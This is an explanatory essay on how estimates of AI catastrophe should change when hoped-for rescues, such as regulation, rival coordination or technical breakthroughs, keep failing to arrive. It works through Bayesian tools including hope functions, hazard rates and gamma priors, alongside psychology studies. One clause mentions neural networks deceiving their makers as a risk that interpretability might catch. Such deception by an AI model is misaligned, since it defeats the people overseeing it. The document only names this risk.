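# How to update when hoped-for rescues keep failing to happen

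## What it means to wait for a rescue

People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence often estimate the probability that it will end in catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. This catastrophe estimate is nicknamed p(doom) in the AI debate. Any estimate below 100% leaves some chance that things go well. For many people, much of that chance depends on something that has not happened yet, such as a government stepping in, somebody solving a hard technical problem, or competing companies or countries striking a deal. A rescue, in this sense, is a favourable development that would greatly lower the chance of catastrophe. It could come next month, in twenty years or never. Under probability theory, how much the catastrophe estimate should rise as time passes without a rescue depends heavily on what a person believed beforehand.

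In a 2023 exchange on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, one contributor explained why they had grown more hopeful. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, had said publicly that they were worried. The public and the elites had received an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks, better than the contributor expected. The big labs, especially OpenAI, were saying that superintelligence might come soon, might kill everyone and needed regulation. The contributor had already expected the bad news, such as a very large new project at Google DeepMind. They therefore thought it less likely that the companies would unite, call their products safe and keep the government persuaded until it was too late. They still thought doom was the default, because a government could easily pass a rule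 that failed to fix the problem.

Another contributor agreed that events had gone better than the median forecast but had still become more pessimistic. This contributor had placed most of their hope for survival in a few especially good futures. In one, AI progress stalled before reaching human level. In another, humanity handled the risk with unusual competence, so that by this stage the leading labs would be making serious efforts not to race and fully worked-out proposals for regulation would be under consideration. The contributor believed these futures were no longer possible, and that losing them outweighed avoiding the especially bad ones. The hopeful writer replied that this made sense, but that they had already written off both good futures by 2021.

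Some invented numbers make the disagreement easier to follow. Suppose there are only three futures, in which humanity handles AI superbly (10% chance of catastrophe), muddles along (70%) or handles it terribly (95%). Someone who gives these futures probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20% estimates a 63% chance of catastrophe. Someone who gives them 2%, 68% and 30% estimates 76%. Then both people read a year of news that rules out the two extremes. The first person's estimate rises to 70% and the second's falls to 70%. Neither made a mistake. Their estimates moved in opposite directions because they had been counting on the superb future to different degrees.

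### Rescues with names and rescues without

The rescues that people hope for in AI fall roughly into three kinds. A political awakening would bring regulation that stops anyone from building dangerous kinds of AI for some years. A technical breakthrough might be a way to read a neural network's inner workings well enough to catch it deceiving its makers. Coordination between rivals would, at its best, be an agreement across all the leading labs to work less on making AI more capable and more on making it safe. The three are connected, because a technical solution takes time to find, and regulation or an agreement may provide that time.

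All of these rescues can be named in advance. Probably the longest list of them is *Possible miracles*, a post by Akash on the Effective Altruism Forum, which has nineteen. For example, networks might become easier to interpret as they approach human level, because they start to use human concepts. A newcomer might see the problem from an angle that the few hundred existing researchers had missed. Deep learning might stall. An accident short of disaster might push the labs towards caution. None of the nineteen is government action, which the hopeful writer of 2023 saw becoming more likely, so even a careful list can leave out the rescue that people will wait for next.

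Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for decades, meant the unlisted kind of rescue when he made "miracle" a term of the debate. In a September 2021 chat, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he said he saw no way out through hard work alone. One could only hope for "a miracle that violates some aspect of my background model", which he also called a "positive model violation", and prepare for it without knowing what it would be. A reader later explained the phrase by saying that winning the lottery with a ticket is a surprise, but winning without having bought one shows that you were wrong about how lotteries work.

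The word "miracle" misleads by suggesting a negligible chance. Akash kept it with reservations, worrying that readers would assume a chance below 1% and conclude that they should sit and hope. When the researcher Richard Ngo asked whether the chance of being saved by a miracle was above or below 10%, Yudkowsky answered below, but he attributed much of that low figure to how unprepared people were to use a miracle if one came. He had said in the 2021 chat that a technical miracle would still need a good deal of work before it was of any use, so somebody should already be assembling trustworthy teams who could do that work without publishing it. A rescue can therefore come too late if it leaves too little time for that work before the deadline, the time after which it can no longer prevent the catastrophe.

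It is easier to learn from a rescue's absence if the rescue has a name, because a named rescue comes with signs to look for, and one can say roughly how likely those signs were in a given year. Without such signs, it is hard to say what a year without a rescue means. Still, the failure of any one named rescue may matter little. If nineteen independent rescues each had a 2% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 32%, and ruling one out for good would lower it only to about 30%. Real rescues are not independent (a stall in deep learning and a slowdown in computer chips would probably come together), and a rescue's failure matters much more to anyone who was relying on it alone.

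### Learning from evidence, including silence

A prior probability is how likely a person thinks something is before seeing a piece of evidence, and a posterior probability is how likely they think it is afterwards. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that amounts to a suspicious coin. An analyst thinks the coin is equally likely to be fair or to have an unknown bias, with every possible bias equally plausible. After five tosses all come up heads, the analyst's probability that the coin has an unknown bias rises from a prior of 50% to a posterior of about 84%.

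Bayes' rule updates the prior odds between two accounts by multiplying them by the ratio of how probable the evidence was on each. A fair coin gives five heads in five flips with probability 1/32. A coin of unknown bias gives them with probability 1/6, averaged over all the biases it might have. The ratio is about 5.3, so odds of 1 to 1 become 5.3 to 1 in favor of the coin of unknown bias, a probability of 84%. Evidence that was equally probable on both accounts leaves the odds unchanged, however striking it looks.

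Silence is evidence in the same way. In *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007), Yudkowsky gives the example of Earl Warren, an American politician who was told in February 1942 that Japanese-Americans had committed no sabotage. Warren answered that this was the most ominous sign of all, since it suggested a secret organisation biding its time. Yudkowsky replies that such an organisation might well stay quiet, but silence is even more likely if no organisation exists, so the lack of sabotage should have made Warren think one was less likely.

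Some readers objected that Warren may have been comparing more than two possibilities, and they are partly right. Suppose the prior is 50% for no saboteurs, 30% for disorganised ones and 20% for a disciplined group, and that the chance of seeing no sabotage is 100%, 20% and 90% respectively. If no sabotage is seen, the probability of a disciplined group rises from 20% to 24%, but the probability of saboteurs of any kind falls from 50% to 32%. The same arithmetic applies when people take a government's inaction on AI as a sign that officials must be preparing something big in private. The inaction can make private preparation more likely relative to public preparation, while making it less likely that officials are preparing at all.

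How much a rescue's failure to arrive should change our estimates depends on how likely that failure was. For events that could come at any time, it helps to know the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose a treaty between AI rivals has a hazard rate of 10% a year. Then in any year that begins without a treaty, the chance of getting one during that year is 10%. But the chance, seen from the start, that the treaty will come in exactly the fifth year is only 6.6%, because four years must first pass without one.

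The survival function is the probability that the event has still not happened by a given time. With a steady hazard rate of 10% a year, it is 90% after one year, 59% after five and 35% after ten, since each year multiplies it by 0.9. If the hazard rate changes, the survival function is the product of each year's probability that the event does not happen. For example, rates of 5%, 10% and 20% over three years give 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 68%. The term comes from the study of lifetimes, but here what "survives" is the absence of good news. Bayes' rule uses this probability when the evidence is a quiet period, a stretch of time in which the rescue could have been observed and was not.

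### Today's estimate and tomorrow's

The analyst with the coin is about to toss it a sixth time. Heads has a chance of about 80% and would raise the probability of an unknown bias from 84% to 90%. Tails has a chance of about 20% and would lower it to 60%. The average of these two results, weighted by their chances, is 84%, the same as the analyst's current probability.

This is no accident of the example. For any evidence still to come, today's estimate must equal the average of tomorrow's possible estimates, each weighted by its probability. As Bayesian Spectacles' *A Brief Test of Your Bayesian Intuition* has it, "today's prior is our expectation for tomorrow's posterior". Statisticians and philosophers have known the rule for decades under various names, and in the AI debate it usually goes by the one that Yudkowsky gave it in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). The proof takes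 one line. Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. Then

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E),

because H must be true either together with E or without it. The right-hand side is the weighted average. If a person expects to be more worried tomorrow on average, that person already has a reason to be more worried today.

Joe Carlsmith's essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) applied the rule to catastrophe estimates. In his example, a person is 80% sure that GPT-6, then an unreleased model, will be "scary smart", and would put the probability of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not. Their estimate today should therefore be 42%. Carlsmith thought many such people would give a much lower number because they are not yet frightened of a distant machine. This inconsistency can cost them money. Someone who imagines putting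 doom at only 20% in the scary case will agree now that, if that case arises, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. When the case arises, they value the ticket at $50. Carlsmith admitted to a similar mistake. He had published a 5% estimate of catastrophe by 2070 alongside a 65% chance that the relevant AI systems would exist by then. Together these implied a risk of only about 8% once the systems existed, and on reflection he expected to be much more worried than that.

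The rule applies only if one's later self will reason well. Carlsmith's counterexample is a person with a fear of flying, who knows that a crash will seem far more likely once they are on board but should not raise their estimate now for that reason.

Your present estimate should equal the average of the estimates you might hold later. This rule allows a change in one direction to be much more likely than a change in the other, though people often think it doesn't. Somebody who is 99% sure who won an election can be 99% sure that the newspaper will make them more confident. The 1% chance of a drop to zero balances the 99% chance of a one-point gain. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, makes the same point about forecasts that move steadily one way for weeks, as can be expected when an event could happen at any time before a set date. Still, the chance that an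 estimate will ever double is at most 50%, and the chance that it will ever grow tenfold is at most 10%, since otherwise the average would exceed the present estimate.

If a rescue's arrival would lower your estimate of the chance of catastrophe, its failure to arrive must raise it, because the average of your possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, has to equal your current one. Carlsmith gives an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat on a river. You think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles down, and a 20% chance that a sign one mile down will tell you there is none. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. If you pass the one-mile point and see no sign, that absence alone raises your chance of dying to 10%, because you now know there is a waterfall.

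The size of the rise follows from the averaging rule. Call the present estimate C, the estimate if the rescue arrives this year G, and the chance of its arriving this year r. If the year passes without it, and brings no other news, the estimate should go up by

(C − G) × r / (1 − r).

Suppose a person's estimate is 40% and would drop to 10% if a rescue came. If the rescue had a 2% chance of coming this year, a year without it raises the estimate to 40.6%. With a 10% chance the estimate rises to 43.3%, with 25% to 50%, and with 50% to 70%. The chance cannot be above two thirds, because the estimate after a year without a rescue would then have to exceed 100%. Anybody who is at 40% and also thinks such a rescue will very probably come this year therefore holds inconsistent beliefs.

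### Two errors

The formula can also be run backwards to check whether someone is overreacting to a quiet year. Somebody who raises their probability of doom from 40% to 60% because a year passed without a rescue is implying that the rescue had a 40% chance of coming that year. Few people would have given it such a high chance when the year began. If they would have said 5%, they should have raised their probability of doom by only about one and a half percentage points. When people are waiting for a bad event, a quiet period should instead lower their estimate. A comment on *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* considers somebody who puts 50% on doom and spreads it evenly over the next ten years. An uneventful week should lower that person's estimate by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

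A worse version of this error is to count the rescue's arrival as bad news too. Yudkowsky borrows an illustration from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how the courts reasoned. The courts took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, on the grounds that witches take care to seem virtuous. An AI pessimist reasons the same way if they read the lack of regulation as a sign that nobody is paying attention, and each new regulation as a sign that governments will only ever pass weak ones. If one of these is bad news, the other must be at least slightly good news.

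The opposite error is to assume that nothing has changed because no rescue came this year. That is correct only if the rescue had no chance of coming this year, or if its coming would not have changed the estimate. The hopeful writer of 2023 had little reason to update when the best futures disappeared, because they had given those futures almost no weight since 2021 and their estimate was already higher as a result. Someone who had kept some hope in those futures would not be justified in leaving their estimate unchanged when those futures failed to appear.

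## When the rescue may not be coming at all: the hope function

Someone who has waited a long time for a rescue may think that it probably isn't coming, but that if it is, it must be close. These thoughts are compatible, and both can become truer with each month that passes without a rescue. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, showed how this works using the examples of a lost letter and a late bus. Their model applies to any rescue that has a limited number of chances to happen and may not happen at all.

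### A letter and a bus

You are looking for a letter. Your assistant puts your letters in your desk 80% of the time and somewhere else the other 20%. The desk has eight drawers, and a letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of them. You open the drawers one after another and find nothing. The long-term hope is the probability that the letter is in the desk, and the short-term hope is the probability that it is in the next drawer.

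Both follow from Bayes' rule. Call the number of places n, the prior probability that the object is in one of them L0, and the number of empty places so far i. If the object is in one of the n places, the chance that the first i are empty is (n − i)/n. If it is in none of them, that chance is 1. After i failures the long-term hope is therefore

L(i) = [L0 × (n − i)/n] / [L0 × (n − i)/n + (1 − L0)] = (n − i)L0 / (n − iL0).

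The n − i places still to search are equally likely, so the short-term hope is L(i) divided by their number:

S(i) = L0 / (n − iL0).

Before you open anything, the long-term hope is 80% and the short-term hope is 1 in 10. After one empty drawer they are 78% and 1 in 9. After four they are 67% and 1 in 6. After seven they are both 1 in 3, or 33%, because only one drawer is left.

A pre-college student at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem found a way to get these answers by counting. Each drawer starts with a 10% chance of holding the letter, so the 20% chance that the letter is elsewhere is equivalent to two more drawers that you cannot open, which makes ten equally likely places. Each empty drawer rules out one place, so every remaining place becomes more likely, including the next drawer. But you can never rule out the two places outside the desk, so they make up a growing share of those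 that remain. After four empty drawers, six places are left, and four of them are in the desk.

Waiting is the same problem, with intervals of time in place of drawers. You are a tourist at a bus stop at 11:30 at night. Buses run punctually every half hour, but only 60% of the routes run this late, and you don't know whether yours does. If it does, the bus is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. Each interval without a bus is like an empty drawer, and the 40% chance that the service has stopped is like four drawers you cannot open.

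| Time, with no bus so far | Chance that it comes by midnight | Chance that it comes in the next five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 11:30 | 60% | 10% |
| 11:35 | 56% | 11% |
| 11:45 | 43% | 14% |
| 11:55 | 20% | 20% |

A bill to regulate dangerous AI could follow the same path. Suppose it has a 60% chance of passing in a six-month session, with every month equally likely. If it has not passed after five months, the chance that it will pass at all has dropped from 60% to 20%, while the chance that it will pass in the next month has doubled from 10% to 20%. This short-term hope is the hazard rate for the next month. If there will be no later session, the never-probability (the chance that the rescue will not come however long one waits) has risen from 40% to 80%.

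Both numbers matter for deciding what to do. Falk and colleagues describe a geneticist expecting a call from his dean between 10 and 11 a.m. He was putting flies to sleep one bottle at a time to examine them, and an interruption would let them wake and escape. As the hour went on, he rightly thought the dean less likely to call, but he was also right to grow more nervous about starting another bottle. Similarly, the officials who would have to enforce the AI bill have more reason to be ready in the last month of the session than in the first, although they have less reason to expect a law.

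Long-term hope falls mostly near the end of the search. The first empty drawer lowers it by only 2 percentage points. The first six together lower it by 30, from 80% to 50%, and the last two take away the remaining 50. This follows from the averaging rule, because a failure has to move an estimate further when success was more likely, and each empty drawer makes success in the next one more likely. So a person who is still fairly hopeful halfway through a legislative session is not necessarily ignoring the evidence.

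A rising hazard rate does not mean that the later months looked more promising at the outset. In a novel by Graham Greene, Dr Fischer offers six guests a barrel of six Christmas crackers. He tells them that five hold large cheques and the sixth holds a bomb, though the bomb may be a hoax. Mrs Montgomery pushes to the front because "the odds would never be as favorable again". If there is a 50% chance that the bomb is real, the first guest has a 1 in 12 chance of setting it off. If five crackers turn out to be safe, the sixth guest faces a 1 in 7 chance. But somebody else may set off the bomb before a later guest's turn. Falk and colleagues took this into account and found that, before anyone pulled a cracker, every position carried the same 1 in 12 chance, so Mrs Montgomery gained nothing by hurrying.

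### What the result depends on

An Arthur Conan Doyle story shows what happens when the never-probability is zero. Sherlock Holmes deduces that one of six plaster busts of Napoleon contains a pearl. If he is certain, L0 is 1 and the long-term hope stays at 100% however many busts are empty. The short-term hope climbs from 1 in 6 to certainty at the last bust, where Holmes does find the pearl. D. E. H. Jones, whose 1966 article in *New Scientist* inspired the example, thought a scientist would start by giving Holmes's theory about a 50% chance of being right. After five empty busts, that scientist would give the sixth only a 1 in 7 chance.

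Someone who is certain that a legislature will act this session is in Holmes's position. Their hope stays at 100% through each quiet month until the last one passes, when it falls to zero. Even a small initial doubt changes this. If they start with a 95% chance spread equally over six months, their long-term hope after five quiet months is 76%, so their doubt has grown from 5% to 24%.

The limited number of places to look matters just as much. Falk and colleagues imagine an absent-minded professor who immediately forgets which drawers she has searched, and so may open the same one again. An empty drawer is still evidence that the letter is not in the desk, but it no longer brings her closer to the end of the search. After seven failures her long-term hope is 61%, compared with 33% for a careful searcher, and the chance that the next drawer will hold the letter has fallen from 10% to under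 8%. Both hopes would also fall if you were waiting for a bus that comes at random, once every half hour on average, on a route that may have closed. You could wait for hours without ever having reason to think the bus must be close.

The model also assumes that all the places are equally likely, which many political processes would violate. Suppose again that the bill has a 60% chance of passing, but half of that chance falls in the sixth month because legislators leave hard decisions to the end. After five quiet months, the chance that it will pass is 43%, not 20%, because early silence is weak evidence when a decision usually comes at the last minute.

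Some rescues have a closed window. A vote on a fixed day has a single slot, and an international summit lasts a few days. A bill in the US Congress has up to two years, because bills that haven't passed lapse when a Congress ends, and their supporters have to introduce them again. In each case people know the closing date in advance, and each quiet week uses up some of a limited number of chances.

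Some hope usually remains after such a window closes, however. Suppose the chance of a law is 60% this session and 20% next session, with a 20% chance that it never comes. If this session ends without a law, the chance of one next session rises from 20% to 50%, while the chance of ever getting one falls from 80% to 50%. Anyone who would be content with a law in either session should treat the two sessions as sets of drawers in the same desk.

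A political awakening, a private understanding between rival labs and a technical breakthrough have no closing date. Researchers looking for a breakthrough also have no fixed list of approaches to exhaust, because they can think of new ones. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) models a researcher who does not know whether a problem is easy or hard, or whether any given approach is sound, and who can always come up with another approach. In this model, a run of failures can raise hope for a particular approach. After setting one approach aside, the researcher becomes more confident in it as they work on a second without success. The new failure makes the problem look harder, and even a sound approach may take a long time to solve a hard problem, so the earlier failure is weaker evidence against the first approach.

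The fact that sensible people keep searching is also not a sign that success is near. Benkert and Letina (2024), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, consider a researcher who can invest in several projects, at most one of which can succeed. If the search is worth starting, the best policy is to continue until something works, even though nothing may ever work. A lab that keeps funding safety research may be right to do so even if it has no reason to think a solution is close.

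### How people answer the problems

Falk and colleagues gave the desk and bus problems to 61 students in Massachusetts, 36 of them psychology undergraduates and 25 in their last years of high school. Each student answered one problem about the desk and one about the bus, one on the long-term chance and the other on the short-term chance. For one problem the students gave numbers, and for the other they said only whether the chance had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. The researchers told them to trust their common sense and asked them to explain their reasoning.

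Thirty-five students gave answers in which the long-term chance fell, and 27 gave answers in which the short-term chance rose, but only 12, about a fifth, got both directions right. None gave a correct set of numbers. In a pilot study that asked 42 law students in Jerusalem about an escaped prisoner and a forgetful professor, 8 got both directions right, also about a fifth.

Two thirds of the answers came from holding constant a probability that should have changed. Some students held the long-term chance constant. "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" one of them wrote. For the bus, that would mean still giving it a 60% chance at 11:55, when the right answer is 20%. Others held the chance per slot at its starting value of 10% and took 10 points off the long-term chance for every slot that passed, which leaves only 10% at 11:55. The first mistake would make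 someone waiting for a rescue too hopeful, and the second would make them too gloomy. The two mistakes were about equally common, and 13 students made one on the desk problem and the other on the bus problem.

Falk and colleagues suspect that introductory statistics was partly to blame. The students had learned that a run of heads does not make tails more likely, and several compared the desk to a lottery or to the sex of the next baby. But unlike a coin toss, which gives no information about the next toss, opening an empty drawer rules out a place where the letter might have been. The students also seemed to think of the 80% as a property of the desk, when it described what they knew about the letter.

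The researchers then rewrote the desk problem to make the counting method visible. The letter was now certain to be in a desk with ten drawers, but two were locked and the assistant had gone home with the keys. Of 54 students who tried this version, 18 answered correctly. In a larger survey of 109 students in Jerusalem, 44% got the long-term numbers right and 67% the short-term numbers. All 163 students then answered the bus problem, and none got it right.

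The likely reason is that nothing at a bus stop corresponds to the locked drawers. Falk and colleagues point out that to create a counterpart, one would have to change the story so that the bus is certain to come between 11:30 and 12:20 but the tourists leave at midnight. The numbers would be the same. So for people who cannot wait beyond a certain point, a rescue that comes too late counts the same as one that never comes. Writing down those outcomes as places on the list may help them, because people seem to lose track of possibilities they cannot see.

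*Waiting for the bus* (Teigen and Keren, 2007) later found much the same difficulty with a different bus, one that leaves early on 10% of days and is more than ten minutes late on another 10%. Fred arrives on time and waits ten minutes without seeing it. On the other 80% of days the bus would have come by now, so Fred can rule those days out. The two remaining cases are equally likely, so his chance of catching the bus is 50%. Across 16 versions of the problem, most people answered 10% or 90%. They kept using percentages that applied to all days, although Fred's wait had ruled out most of them.

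### How people wait

People do better with waits they know from experience. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked 350 undergraduates to predict how long various things would last in total, given how long they had lasted so far. For human lives, films and the careers of US representatives, the typical answers were very close to the best possible ones. The students also understood that different things call for different rules. They expected a man of 83 to have fewer years left than a man of 18, but the longer someone had been on hold, the longer they expected the remaining wait to be. The curve that best fitted the 158 answers about being on hold amounts to expecting a further wait of about a third of the time already spent.

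These were single guesses, but people waiting for a rescue guess repeatedly about the same event. Orr (2025), in *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts*, describes a train passenger who keeps saying that the trip will take 50 minutes in total. At minute 41, this answer fits a belief that such trips typically take about 50 minutes. By minute 49, it fits only a belief that they typically take about 32, though nothing has happened on the train to justify the change. Someone who predicts every year that a treaty will come by 2030 has the same problem as 2030 approaches, unless there has been real news about the treaty. Orr compared this model with 401 forecasts by 39 people on the forecasting site Metaculus of when the Omicron wave of COVID-19 would peak. He provisionally concludes that the model is incomplete, partly because it leaves out the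 new information that forecasters pick up along the way.

All of this concerns what people say, and they might act more sensibly than they answer. McGuire and Kable (2011), in *Time-interval statistics adaptively modulate decision makers' willingness to wait for delayed outcomes*, tested this with real money on 40 people in a New Jersey shopping mall. For ten minutes, each person could either wait an unpredictable time for 15 cents or take 1 cent at once and start a new round. For half of them, the delay was equally likely to be anything up to 12 seconds, so the longer they had waited, the sooner they could expect the money. This is a closed window with no never-probability, like Holmes's busts. For the other half, most delays were short but some lasted up to 90 seconds, so a long wait suggested a longer one to come, and people earned more by giving up after a few seconds.

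Both groups learned the difference without anyone explaining it. Over an 11-second stretch, the typical person was willing to wait 9.7 seconds in the closed window and 3.3 seconds in the open one. But people found it harder to give up at the right time than to be patient. Those in the closed window earned $10.69 out of a possible $11.25 or so, while those in the open window earned $7.29 out of about the same maximum.

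They also had ten minutes to practice, whereas nobody can practice waiting for an AI treaty. Lempert, Schaefer and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical information about reward timing is insufficient for promoting optimal persistence decisions*, told people about the pattern of delays in several ways, including simply describing it, but people still had to learn from their own decisions when to quit. Temperament matters too. When Chen, Fulford and McGuire (2022) gave 141 people a waiting task of this kind twice, three weeks apart, those who were more persistent the first time tended to be more persistent the second time. So two people who agree about the evidence may still give up on a rescue years apart.

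Looking for work is closer to waiting for a rescue, since it can last for months and a great deal depends on it. Mueller, Spinnewijn and Topa (2021), in *Job Seekers' Perceptions and Employment Prospects*, found that people do not lower their estimates of their chances of finding a job as their unemployment continues. In one of the two surveys they used, 948 unemployed Americans estimated their chances monthly, up to 12 times each. People who had just lost their jobs were about right on average, while those long out of work were much too optimistic. If anything, individuals' estimates rose slightly as the months went by.

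Mueller and colleagues also attribute about 85% of the slowdown in finding work among the long-term unemployed to sorting, though with a wide margin of error. People with good prospects find jobs and leave the group, so those who remain are increasingly people whose prospects were poor from the start. The same sorting would happen among 100 tourists waiting at 100 different bus stops at 11:30, 60 of them on routes that are still running. Suppose 50 have caught their bus by 11:55. Of the 50 still waiting, 40 are on routes that had stopped before they arrived. Each of the 50 should now think it much less likely that their bus is running, even though their waiting has not made any bus less likely to run.

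However, the job seekers may have been less stubborn than they look. *Understanding Expectations in Job Search* (He and Kircher, 2024) used the same survey to compare what people said about the next three months with what they said about the next twelve. The answers implied that job seekers expected their chances to fall by about 18% with each further month of unemployment. But national unemployment kept falling during those years, which they had not expected, and this raised their estimates by about as much as the waiting had lowered them. People who had no such surprise did report worse chances as time went on. Likewise, someone whose hope of a rescue has not changed after a quiet year may have lowered it because of the silence and raised it again because of something else.

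## When the rate of rescue is unknown

A treaty between AI rivals has no final date by which it must happen, unlike the letter search, which ends at the desk's last drawer, or the tourists' wait for a bus, which ends at midnight. People waiting for a treaty therefore cannot count down the chances that remain. What they learn from a period without one depends on what they believed about the hazard rate, and especially on how sure of it they were.

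Start with somebody who is completely sure. They know that a treaty has a constant hazard rate of 10% a year. If it can come at any moment, this works out at a 9.5% chance in any one year, and the probability of t quiet years is e^(−0.1t). Once five quiet years have passed, the probability of another t is

e^(−0.1(5 + t)) / e^(−0.1 × 5) = e^(−0.1t),

and the five years have dropped out. The treaty is as likely to come next year as it was at the start, and there is still an even chance of waiting about seven more years. Statisticians call such a wait memoryless. The person's catastrophe estimate may still rise, because a quiet year brings any deadline a year closer, but they have learned nothing about treaties. People learn from a quiet period only if they had some doubt about the rate to begin with, or about whether it stays the same over time.

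### Doubt about the rate

Geophysicists have the same problem with earthquakes. In *The Paradox of the expected Time until the Next Earthquake*, Sornette and Knopoff show that a longer quiet spell since the last earthquake can mean a longer expected wait for the next, even at a constant rate, if you have to estimate that rate from past gaps. Suppose three past gaps add up to 30 years. Their formula treats the current gap as if it had just ended, adding it to the total and dividing by four. This gives an average gap of 7.5 years just after an earthquake, 10 after ten quiet years, and 12.5 after twenty. Dividing by the three finished gaps instead gives longer waits, which grow in the same way. The estimate grows, even though nothing about the fault has changed, because long gaps are more likely when the rate is low.

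A rescue that has never happened has no past gaps to average, so a prior has to stand in for them. The usual choice is a gamma distribution, a curve that spreads belief over all the possible rates. It has two settings, a and b, and an average of a/b. Holding it is roughly like having watched b years of comparable history and seen a rescues. The curve gives each rate λ a weight proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ). At that rate, t quiet years have probability e^(−λt). Bayes' rule multiplies the two, which gives λ^(a−1) × e^(−(b+t)λ). This is another gamma curve, with b + t in place of b, so after t quiet years the expected rate is

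a / (b + t).

Two people can both expect a rate of 10% a year but differ in how sure they are. One has a vague prior, with a = 1 and b = 10, and would not be astonished by a true rate of 1% or 30%. The other has a firm prior, with a = 10 and b = 100, and is 95% sure that the rate lies between about 5% and 17%. If both update correctly, the first person's expected rate falls to 6.7% after five years without a rescue and 5% after ten, while the second's falls only to 9.5% and then 9.1%.

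The expected rate halves after b quiet years, whatever a is. So if someone says that five quiet years have halved their hopes for a treaty, their original estimate must have rested on the equivalent of only five years of observation. That may be as much as anyone knows about AI treaties, but then they should not have been very confident in the original estimate.

Tom Davidson used rules of this kind in a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy to estimate when somebody would build artificial general intelligence (AI able to do roughly any intellectual work that people can), given that nobody had done so by 2020. His approach treats each year as a trial. It needs a probability of success in the first trial and a number of "virtual successes", which corresponds to *a*. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that this number determines how quickly failure should lower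 the estimate. With a first-trial probability of 10%, one virtual success gives the same figures as the vague prior above, and ten give the same figures as the firm prior.

Davidson also had to choose a date from which to count, and for rescues this choice can matter more than the prior. If we use the vague prior and count the wait for an AI treaty from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, there have been 70 quiet years by 2026 and the expected rate has fallen to about 1.3%. If we count from late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, there have been only four quiet years and the expected rate is 7.1%. The later date is easier to defend because governments had little reason to consider a treaty before then, and years in which a rescue was out of the question should not count as quiet ones.

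Even the unit of time can change the estimate. Laplace's rule of succession, the oldest rule of this type, puts the chance of success after n failures and no successes at 1/(n + 2). Before any observations, it gives a treaty that could come at any time a 50% chance of coming in the first year if we count in years, but 92% if we count in months. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) points out this problem and proposes a version that doesn't depend on the unit. After n years without an event, it puts the chance of one in the next m years at m/(m + n), so after five such years the chance is 17% for the next year and 50% for the next five. This amounts to a gamma prior with a = 1 and b = 0, which suits someone who knows nothing about how governments behave, and most people waiting for a rescue know more than that.

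### Constant rates that look like a falling one

The sorting that leaves mostly poor prospects among the long-term unemployed can also make a constant rate look like a falling one. Frank Proschan explained this in 1963 using air-conditioning units on Boeing 720 airliners. According to the University of Surrey's *Christmas, the perfect time to read up on the failure statistics* (2013), he worried about pooling failure times from different aircraft, since this assumes that all the units are alike. Units on any one aircraft failed at a roughly constant rate, but the rate differed between aircraft. In the pooled record, the longer a unit had run without failing, the less likely it was to fail soon, because the long runs came mostly from aircraft with low failure rates.

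Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give a similar example about people released from prison. Suppose that 80% of them reoffend at a constant rate of 6% per period and the other 20% at a constant rate of 1%. The group's rate starts at 5%. Among those who have not yet reoffended, it falls to 3.7% after 25 periods and 2.2% after 50, although no individual's rate has changed.

A person who is unsure of a single rate reasons in the same way, except that the groups are hypothetical. For example, they may not know whether governments respond to AI quickly or slowly, and each year without a response makes the slow rate more probable. The rate they expect falls, even though the true rate is constant in either case.

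How to respond depends on why the rate fell. If officials lose interest in AI as the years go by, a campaign to renew their interest might restore the earlier rate. If they were always slow, the campaign would have to make them faster than they have ever been. Vaupel and Yashin warn that policies can go wrong when people mistake one of these explanations for the other.

Another of their examples, oil exploration, bears on technical rescues. Over a century, finding a given amount of oil took more and more drilling, but geologists need not have been getting worse. Companies tend to find the biggest and easiest fields first, so the remaining fields could have become harder to find faster than geologists improved. If researchers likewise solve the easier problems in AI safety first, the remaining ones will take longer, even if the researchers are getting better. A slowdown in breakthroughs would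 then be weak evidence that the field is failing.

### Doubt about whether it can happen at all

A gamma prior gives no weight to a rate of exactly zero. It therefore implies that the rescue will come eventually, however slowly, and many people doubt that. To allow for the doubt, let q be the probability that the rescue can happen and λ its rate if it can. The probability of t quiet years is e^(−λt) if it can happen and 1 if it can't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it can happen after t quiet years is

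q(t) = q × e^(−λt) / (q × e^(−λt) + 1 − q).

With q at 50% and λ at 20% a year, the chance that a rescue ever comes falls from 50% to 27% after five quiet years and 12% after ten. The chance of a rescue in the next year falls too, because this wait has no fixed limit, unlike the search of a desk with a set number of drawers.

This person also starts with an expected rate of 10% a year, which is half of 20%. After five quiet years the expected rate is 5.4%, close to the 6.7% of the person with the vague gamma prior. But after twenty it is 0.4%, against 3.3%. At the outset, the two would have given almost the same probability to five quiet years (68% and 67%), so those years are little evidence about which of them is right. They could make similar forecasts about a treaty for years before noticing that only one of them had thought it might be impossible.

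The faster a possible rescue would come, the more its absence counts against it. Five years without rescue lower the same 50% starting probability to only 48% if the rate is 2% a year, but to less than 1% if the rate is 100% a year, which means an average wait of one year. Anyone who thinks that governments would act within about a year, if they were ever going to act, should have almost no hope of it after five years without action.

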